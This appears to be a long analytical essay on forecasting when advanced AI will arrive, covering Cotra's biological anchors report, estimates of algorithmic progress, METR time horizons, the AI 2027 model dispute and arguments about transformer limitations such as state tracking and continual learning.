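Forecasters can look up recent growth rates, but they have to estimate R. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that many of its inputs were not well established.

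Cotra based several guesses at the required computation on biology. A low one was the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. A very high one was the computation that the nervous systems of all animals did over evolutionary history, with a median of about 10⁴¹ operations. (Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³.) Other guesses, between these two, were for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra weighted the guesses and combined them with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

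The brain's computation per second is a question for neuroscientists. To get from there to the cost of training, Cotra needed deep learning. Roughly, she multiplied three things:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

The number of examples depends on how training data should grow with model size. Cotra assumed that data grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. A network with 1,000 times as many parameters would require about 250 times as much data under the first rule and 1,000 times as much under the second. This fourfold difference amounts to about seven months in the worked example.

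The seconds per example matter far more. Cotra called this the horizon, meaning how long a model has to act before it gets a signal of how well it did. A language model gets one at every token, while a model learning to run a company might wait months. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the requirement by 3,600, which adds 3.3 years to the example forecast. A one-year horizon multiplies it by about 30 million and adds nearly seven years.

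To choose a horizon, a forecaster has to judge whether a model trained mostly on short predictions can learn to carry out long plans. This judgment requires knowledge of deep learning, specifically of training methods and how skills transfer from one task to another. It depends little on whether the network is recurrent or a transformer.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the choice of horizon made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Alexander can't tell whether this was good method or good luck. But the finding is about Cotra's average, and a forecaster who had confidently picked a horizon of seconds or years would have got a very different date. At 2.5-fold growth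 a year, about what the next version of the model assumed, switching from a one-second to a one-year horizon shifts the date by 19 years.

Some people who like the biological anchors method use it to set limits on when advanced AI might arrive rather than to pick a date. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method very useful for this purpose. The early limit has not held up well. By Alexander's account, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as today's typical median forecast.

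### The estimate of algorithmic progress

Alexander finds that Cotra got most of the hard parts right. She expected progress to come from much larger training runs, and it did. She also came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated about 200%. In the worked example, the higher rate shortens the time from 8.4 years to 5.6.

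Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012. The most recent one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

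She then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI, which might also need progress on several partly separate problems such as vision, language and movement. At the adjusted rate of 1.3 a year, the compute required halves only about every 32 months. With the unadjusted 1.7, the wait in the worked example is 7.2 years. So of the 2.8 years of error, about 1.6 came from relying on image classifiers and 1.2 from the adjustment.

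Someone who knew more about architectures might have done a little better. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Someone who worked on language models might have doubted that image classifiers were a good guide, especially since language models had recently changed architecture and image classifiers had not.

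But the more obvious problem was a lack of effort and data. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She knew of only one other paper that tried to measure these trends systematically, and it mostly covered other kinds of software. A blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness just by reading her caveat and seeing how much depended on the number. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that the model used single values for inputs like this one instead of probability distributions, which would have shown how uncertain the result was.

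Alexander concludes that one misestimated parameter can ruin an otherwise excellent forecast, and that correcting this one would have brought Cotra's very close to current views. The evidence for the second claim, John Crox's 2025 update of a related model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, is weaker than it looks. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox changed two things. The new growth rates for compute and algorithms moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and so cut the model's compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². Without this judgement about existing systems, the date stays in the mid-2030s.

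A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that if social pressure made a date in the 2050s feel reasonable, Cotra might have unintentionally offset a higher rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. Alexander answers that she had little freedom to do so, because there was only one real study of algorithmic progress to use and her other inputs were mostly right. The commenter points out that Cotra gave about five reasons for moving her median to 2040 in 2022, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So there were other reasonable ways to reach an earlier date. A model with many inputs therefore gives its author plenty of room to arrive at a comfortable answer, however well the author understands neural networks, though this doesn't show that Cotra was biased.

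### How much the transformer contributed

Language models switched from LSTMs to transformers, while image classifiers improved gradually. If architecture affects timelines, the effect should be easiest to see in language models.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made an early comparison of LSTMs and transformers in their 2020 paper on scaling laws. The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after roughly a hundred tokens of context, while the transformers kept getting better.

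Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much compute the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved. They trained both kinds of model at several sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, tuned the learning rates the same way, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. They estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of the large training runs of 2017.

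The saving grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute, C, increases. Ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove, we can suppose that the LSTM's loss is proportional to C^(−p) and the transformer's to C^(−q), with q larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that the saving is proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If p were four fifths of q, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A test on small models would therefore show that the transformer is a useful improvement but miss most of its eventual value.

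Most of the other changes they tested did not behave like this. A modern transformer and one with several components from around 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate. The newer components, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word order, mostly saved less than a factor of two each. The savings also overlapped. For small models, multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

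Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the large training runs of 2023, at about 10²² operations. At that scale, they estimate that moving from an LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 correction to how companies divided compute between parameters and data, since Kaplan's paper had recommended too little data. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale the move to transformers accounts for 72% of it. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated the whole gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

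The figure of 352 deserves less confidence than the figure of 29 because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, which covers models with tens of millions of parameters at most. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Still, the saving grew with scale within the range the experiments measured, so the finding that it depends on scale doesn't require the long extrapolation.

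At 12-fold annual growth, a 77-fold saving equals about 1.7 years of growth, and a 352-fold saving about 2.4. In the worked example, a forecaster who failed to foresee another architecture as important as the transformer would be wrong by around two years, slightly less than the error from a thousandfold mistake about the requirement. The real error would probably be smaller, because a growth rate taken from the past already includes the average effect of such discoveries.

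Knowledge of architectures is more useful for judging whether the past rate of algorithmic progress will continue. Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured rate depends heavily on which architecture is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its yearly improvement on that baseline is zero. The models in the series get bigger without any new discoveries, and the comparison with an LSTM makes this growth look like progress in algorithms.

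A forecaster who multiplies compute growth (c) by algorithmic progress (a), without knowing that algorithmic gains can depend on scale, treats the two as independent. In the table, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold after two years lengthens the wait to 6.9 years if algorithms keep improving threefold. Under the extreme assumption that all the algorithmic gain came from increasing scale, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute would halve that of algorithms too, from threefold to about 1.7-fold, and the wait would be 9.1 years. The 2.2-year difference comes entirely from how architectures scale. An economist who knows the scaling literature could learn about this dependence from one paper, but someone who only copies a growth rate from a website would miss it.

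### Spending, data and automated research

Physical compute is the input for which knowledge of architectures helps least, because its growth depends mainly on money, chips, electricity and construction. Published estimates of this growth are good. Epoch AI, for example, argues that longer lead times will slow investment in compute. Companies may be able to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that share can't rise forever.

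Forecasting the effect of data requires more technical judgement. Under the 2022 scaling-law constants, a millionfold increase in physical compute, split into 1,000 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data, would cut the loss from limited size to about 10% of its present value and the loss from limited data to about 14%. If new data ran out and companies put all the extra compute into parameters, the loss from limited size would fall below 1% of its present value, but the loss from limited data wouldn't fall at all. A forecaster can take the formula and an estimate of the remaining text from published work. It is harder to judge how well repeated text, AI-written text or practice on tasks with checkable answers can replace new human writing, and experience training models helps with that.

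The quality of data matters as well as the amount. Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no experiments on data quality, cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while a tenfold gain was claimed for one newer collection. They also cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that title is right, someone who curates training data may now know more about the rate of algorithmic progress than someone who designs attention layers.

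Cotra's framework can accommodate this sort of disagreement. As one commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* pointed out, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can assume a much higher compute requirement and then let it fall at whatever rate data collection improves. But the forecaster then has to estimate that rate without help from the framework.

The last input is how much AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy added this to the compute-based approach. His best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew at a steady 12-fold a year, the increase would take 3.7 years, but in Davidson's model the partly capable AI speeds up the research, which shortens the interval.

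To set this input, a forecaster has to know what slows research down. If the main constraint is a shortage of people who can write code and design experiments, automated researchers could help enormously. They would help much less if the main constraint is the computing power to run those experiments. And if the value of important discoveries only becomes clear at large scale, as was largely true of the transformer, a million automated researchers running small experiments might miss them. Economists have models of diminishing returns to research, but their parameter values depend on what happens inside laboratories, which few outsiders can check.

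METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When participants supposed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The groups were small, so these results are only suggestive. Much of the gap seems to have come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do, since the groups nearly agreed when given the same assumption about it.

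### Extending a trend in results

Another approach ignores the inputs and extends a measurement of what AI can do. The best known of these measurements is the time horizon. It has little to do with Cotra's horizon, which concerns training. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the human time:

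P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A hypothetical system with h = 2 hours and k = 0.9 would succeed at about 78% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people, and the AI may finish them much faster.

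According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the leading systems has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. During that period, companies adopted mixtures of experts, changed the balance between parameters and data, and began to train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster could have extended the trend without knowing about any of these changes, because its slope reflects the combined effect of companies replacing methods that stop working with better ones. The great attraction of a trend for someone who wants a date is that they don't need to guess which architecture will come next.

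The same feature makes a trend unreliable when its underlying causes change. If growing compute drives the horizon, and compute growth slows in 2028, the horizon will grow more slowly, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier measurements alone. Growth can also speed up. Alexander identifies a jump in the trend around 2024, when companies found that models did better if they used more computation while answering. METR's figures since 2023 show a doubling time of 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth each year, compared with 3.6-fold on the longer trend.

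A technically informed forecaster is better placed to decide which rate to use. One possible explanation for the faster growth is that companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once its share is large, it can only grow as fast as total training compute. If this explanation is right, the 131-day doubling time is temporary. A forecaster who has only the graph can see that the slope changed but cannot tell whether the change will last.

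Some of the difficulty comes from the measurement itself. When METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. In February METR (2026) reported that the newest systems could do almost all of even the larger set, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 hours to 66. At 131 days per doubling, that range covers about 16 months of progress.

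To get a date from the trend, forecasters must choose the horizon that counts as advanced AI, even if the trend is perfect. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier ones. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 100-fold difference in horizon is 6.6 doublings, which would take between 2.4 and 3.6 years at the two rates.

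The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into a single scale to avoid depending on one set of tasks. Its statistical model gives every AI system a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a system's score depends on the difference between the two. On an illustrative benchmark of difficulty 150, a system at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 might score 73% and one at 170 might score 88%. As old benchmarks saturate, harder ones replace them, and systems tested on both link the two, so the scale can continue upwards for as long as people keep writing harder tests.

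The index also doesn't show what causes the trend, and its units are harder to interpret. Anyone who has had a job can understand what a one-month task is, but no score on the index corresponds to a particular job. A forecaster who extends the line therefore has the same problem interpreting the result as one who uses a scaling law.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a timelines model. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. In June 2025 a computational physicist, who claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise, published a long critique of the model's write-up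 and code.

The physicist mainly criticized the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% of the weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, and on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The physicist considered this a strong reason to distrust the curve.

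Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, disagreed. They think that doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which does change the date. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it isn't evidence for the 10%, which the original model had treated as a fixed number with no uncertainty.

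The physicist also ran the model backwards. Its formula for how much AI speeds up AI research implied that AI tools had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its speed without them. Lifland confirmed that this was a bug. The code interpolated between today's speed, 1.1 times normal, and a future speed of 8.5 times normal, when it should have interpolated between the increases over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5. Halfway along, the code gave a speed of 3.06 times normal instead of the intended 1.87.

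The write-up of the more complicated version of the model showed a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves. The physicist also drew six curves that could each be said to fit the time-horizon data, given plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points. The curves' predictions for when the superhuman coder would arrive ranged from less than a year away to never.

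The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms and paid a $500 reward for the errors. Fixing the mistakes the physicist found moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder by about nine months. Combined with another critic's corrections and some of the forecasters' own, the fixes moved the median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters rejected the conclusion that the model was too poor to inform decisions. People who plan careers or policies have to assume something about timelines, and the forecasters argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

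Finding these errors took algebra, patience with someone else's code and the habit of testing a model against past data. The physicist didn't need to know how attention works, and a specialist in attention who lacked those habits would probably have missed the errors. The remaining disagreement has more to do with deep learning. Lifland argues that going from month-long tasks to year-long ones mostly takes better planning and error correction, which are general skills a model can apply repeatedly, so later doublings should be easier. The physicist expects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. Settling this would require knowing how skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which neither side had measured.

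## Arguments from how networks work to what they can achieve

Lifland and the physicist disagreed about whether language models can learn to carry out very long projects. People often disagree in this way about whether some feature of today's networks will keep them from becoming advanced AI. Those who believe one will expect advanced AI later than those who believe nothing will. Forecasters are most likely to need an understanding of deep learning when judging these disputes.

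A careful case for requiring that knowledge has four premises:

1. The date of advanced AI depends heavily on whether current methods are enough, or whether someone still has to discover something new.
2. Whether current methods are enough depends on what they cannot do.
3. What they cannot do follows from their architecture and training.
4. Only someone who understands architecture and training can work out what follows.

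If all four are true, a forecaster without this knowledge is guessing about the thing that matters most.

### If current methods are not enough

When AGI arrives depends a lot on whether current methods are enough to build it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if they are, and a 15% chance if they aren't. If the forecaster is 30% confident that current methods are enough, the overall chance of AGI by 2035 should be about 35%. If the forecaster is 70% confident, it should be about 60%.

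But the 15% matters too, and knowledge of current networks does little to help estimate it. In October 2025, a critic of short timelines put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. The critic argued that large language models need far more examples than people do to learn, and perform badly on anything new. The critic said another approach would have to replace them, and that this approach was "extremely unlikely" to get from first conception to working AGI within seven years.

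Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, agreed that language models would not scale to AGI but thought the critic was far too confident about the seven years. He pointed out that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models amounted to a paper or two, and that seven years later such models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The critic answered with cases of slower progress, such as the four decades between early work on backpropagation and its success in image recognition. Byrnes said he wouldn't have objected to a figure of under 20%.

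The two agreed about language models but disagreed about the date. They had different views on how fast a new technology can develop, and nobody can have working knowledge of a method that doesn't exist yet.

### A chain of swaps

The best support for the premise that limits follow from architecture comes from a series of mathematical proofs about transformers. The proofs concern problems like this one. Five boxes stand in a row, with a coin in box 1. Someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 5 and 2. The coin moves to box 3, then box 5, then box 2. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in box 3.

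A person can solve this by following the coin one swap at a time. A recurrent network can do much the same by recording the current arrangement in its hidden state. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so the state can stay small no matter how many swaps there are.

A transformer that has to answer at once, by contrast, moves information between positions only once per layer, and it has the same number of layers for three swaps as for three million. It doesn't need a separate layer for every swap, because two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, and neighbouring rearrangements combine again. Ten rounds of merging could handle about a thousand swaps, and twenty about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so unless there is a much cleverer shortcut, any given model will fail on a long enough list.

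Hahn (2019) proved an early result of this type in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One of the tasks studied was parity, or deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The clearest version of the proof assumes "hard" attention, where each attention operation uses only the position that matches best. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the symbols so that they draw the model's attention in every layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long the string is. Changing one of the ignored symbols changes the right answer but not the model's answer. The model can avoid this limit only if its number of layers or attention operations grows with the length of the string.

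Real transformers spread their attention over many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, allowed for this and assumed only that the numbers inside the model have limited precision. They proved that a circuit of threshold gates can reproduce anything such a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. These circuits have constant depth, meaning that the longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow with the input. Complexity theorists call the problems they can solve TC⁰.

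Tracking swaps among five objects appears to be outside TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and is widely conjectured to be larger. The same difficulty arises in tracking the variables in a computer program, or the pieces in a chess game when each move is given only as its starting and finishing squares.

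These proofs are narrower than they may sound. Threshold circuits can compute parity, so Hahn's result for hard attention does not carry over to the more realistic model. The swap result needs at least five objects, because with three or four the puzzle is in TC⁰. All of the bounds concern inputs that are "large enough", and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short.

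### Writing out the steps

A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It can write "box 3", then "box 5", then "box 2", and each word it writes becomes part of the input for its next pass. Each step then requires only the previous position and the next swap, so the model can easily do it in one pass. Three million swaps take three million passes, and the fixed number of layers no longer limits how many steps the model can take.

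Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track a sequence of swaps of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of what people regard as practical computation. The proofs assume a slightly modified transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

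Experiments show how well trained models keep track of a changing situation. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people standing in a line, had pairs of them swap places up to ten times, and asked whether one was to the left or right of another. Without writing out its steps, Llama 3 70B was right 82% of the time after one swap but only 54% after two, which is close to chance. When it wrote out its steps, it scored between 72% and 90% across one to ten swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 96% either way. GPT-3.5, an older model, was near chance from the second swap onward even when it wrote out its steps.

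The theorem doesn't explain Llama's failure, because it doesn't apply to three people or to two swaps. Llama had not learned something that its architecture allows. A forecaster who knew only that "transformers can't track state" would have expected this result, but for the wrong reason.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers on lists of up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, where guessing succeeds one time in 60. Models that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased those written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer directly handled short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

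The same researchers erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about the theorem because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and a model trained to rely on its written reasoning may do badly without it for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

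The 2022 bound therefore still holds for a single pass in 2026, but forecasters can no longer infer much from it about what the models can do. A careful reader could have seen this coming. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper states in ordinary prose that the proof does not cover a model that conditions on its own previous output, and a year earlier other researchers had proposed letting models write intermediate steps. To notice the gap, a forecaster had to ask whether the proof covered models that write before they answer. That question is much like the one Collins asked Barish about the prototype. To ask it, a forecaster needs to be able to explain how a transformer produces text, but not to prove theorems about one.

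### What the limit is a limit on

The swap puzzle shows the problem with inferring limits on AI from a network's architecture. A bound on what a transformer can do in a single pass applies to one combination of architecture, training method and way of running the model. The date of advanced AI depends on a research programme in which thousands of people change all three whenever doing so helps. In the case of the swap puzzle, they didn't need to change the architecture to get past the bound.

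To argue that advanced AI will arrive late because neural networks lack some ability, a forecaster must also show that advanced AI needs that ability, that no easy change to the system can supply it, and that researchers are unlikely to find a harder change soon. Understanding networks helps a forecaster judge whether an easy change exists. The other two questions are partly about economics and the pace of research.

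*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a dialogue in which the researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discuss whether limits on configurations ever imply a limit on the programme. Demski describes two changes in training that raised the limit on what models could do. A model trained only to imitate human text can at best do what people have written down in quantity. From late 2022, companies added training on human judgements of the model's answers, which raised the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024 they added training on problems with checkable answers, where the model can discover reasoning that no person demonstrated.

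Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies expecting this to continue. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. An attendee at one of their debates compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, because answering each known weakness gives no information about the weaknesses nobody has noticed. Demski replied that capabilities researchers can fail to fix a weakness and try again, and that AI only has to become good enough at AI research to help with the rest.

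Demski's reply is convincing about whether researchers will succeed, but less so about when. Four obstacles that each take three years to remove would add three years if researchers can work on all of them at once, but 12 if each becomes visible only after researchers remove the one before. Neither man has a way to count the obstacles. Demski admits that his median ranges from single-digit years to decades depending on whom he has talked to recently, which suggests that technical arguments do not settle the date, at least for him.

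He also gave an example of a weakness that had persisted through several generations of models. When asked to prove a new theorem, a model would write a plausible proof containing a basic logical error, and in newer models the error was only harder to find. He suspected that this was a side effect of training models to satisfy requests, not a fundamental limit. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

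### The object on the table

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of convolutional networks, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this because everyone finds it obvious. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered a question about this correctly.

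LeCun's reasoning assumed that text doesn't contain the fact that objects on a table move with it, and that a model can learn only what its text contains. People rarely write this fact down, but they often write about trays, carts, ships and earthquakes, and about what happens to the things on top of them. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a model that has learned the underlying regularity will predict such sentences better.

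An experiment that Demski describes is direct evidence that models can infer rules nobody has stated to them. Researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code.

LeCun knows far more about neural networks than almost anyone who forecasts AI, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain his mistake. The weak claim was about what billions of pages of text imply, which nobody could work out from the architecture. It also covered every future model, so one counterexample was enough to refute it.

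The example doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. GPT-4 isn't a perfect test of a model trained on text alone, because OpenAI built it to accept images as well. Answering a question about a table is also much easier than controlling a robot to clear one. A forecaster could have rejected "never" and still expected AI to acquire physical skills late.

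### Models with fixed weights

A newer argument concerns learning after training. A language model's weights usually stop changing when a company releases it, whereas a person's brain keeps changing over 20 years in a profession. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but it starts the next conversation with the same weights.

Byrnes (2026) develops the argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His example of real learning is a program such as AlphaZero, which started from random weights and became expert at board games by playing against itself. Suppose we train a transformer to predict the moves of such a program as it improves over a million steps, and then fix the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, which goes on learning, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight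 changes using only the temporary values it computes as it runs. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, even if the transformer made 10,000 passes with written reasoning.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to turn this into a prediction. If developers removed all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, trained the model, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, he predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, since eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build them up before it has to start again on the next pass.

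This is another form of the swap puzzle, and a commenter gave the corresponding answer. The model can write notes on what it has worked out, perhaps as an explanation suited to its own early layers, and later passes can build on them. The stored keys and values for those notes would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook material, so a model that cannot understand the textbook won't understand them either.

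The theorems show that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including running a learning algorithm, but they don't settle the dispute. Byrnes accepts that a model could run one in a trivial sense, by following instructions it doesn't understand. He denies that training will produce a model that learns by running such an algorithm in practice. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement learning might improve them. Byrnes notes that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

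What models could do by late 2026 weakens some versions of the argument more than others. The critic of AGI by 2032 saw evidence of a basic weakness in the fact that no language model had made a novel discovery, but models have since produced new proofs in mathematics. Models also complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, often in code they have never seen. Byrnes answers that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do this by recombining what it knows, without learning anything new. He may be right, but almost any success could be explained this way afterwards. The linear algebra test is better because it specifies in advance what would count as learning.

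Even if Byrnes is right, the limit again applies to a particular configuration. He warns readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence, and he expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning, with code that keeps changing the weights. The best-known obstacle to continual learning is that a network trained on a new task tends to forget the old one. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out that the same network can usually do both tasks well if it trains on them together, so a shortage of room in the weights is not the main cause. The problem therefore looks more like one of method, which researchers may solve, though this doesn't show when.

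Continual learning also has partial substitutes. Another commenter cited work that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of weight changes for a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. A company that trains a new model every few months is also changing the weights, though slowly and at great expense. Whether advanced AI needs anything better depends partly on the milestone. An AI that replaces a professional with 20 years' experience may well need it. The commenter who defended written notes doubts that automating AI research requires it, since so much of the relevant knowledge is already in the training data.

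### Diagnoses that held up

Reasoning from how networks work has also had successes. By the early 1990s, researchers had traced the failure of recurrent networks on long sequences to the vanishing gradient. Someone who understood this could predict that more training alone would not help much, but that a design that preserved the error signal would, as the LSTM later confirmed.

The case for parallel training was just as sound. In 2017, someone who understood both the chips and the networks had good reason to expect the transformer to spread.

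In both cases, researchers reasoned from a mechanism they could measure to a comparison between two designs. Anyone who doubted the conclusion could test it by training both designs. Neither prediction was about how capable the better design would eventually become, or when.

It was also hard to tell which of two correct observations about an architecture would matter more. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that parallelism is the source of both the transformer's strength and its weakness, since a computation that runs in parallel can't also have many steps that depend on one another. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. In 2019, Hahn could cite both the transformer's practical success and some evidence that LSTMs handled nested structure better. The transformer's success turned out to matter far more, but people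 couldn't tell this from the mechanisms and found out by training larger models.

### The brain and backpropagation

Some arguments from mechanisms support early dates instead. *Brains and backprop* (2018) asks whether human-level AI needs a learning method that nobody has discovered, and proposes that neuroscience could answer the question. If the brain learns by something like backpropagation, then evolution and engineers have found the same solution, deep learning is on the right track, and timelines are short. If evolution could have used backpropagation but found something better, an important idea is missing and timelines are long. If evolution could not have produced backpropagation, the comparison provides little evidence about timelines.

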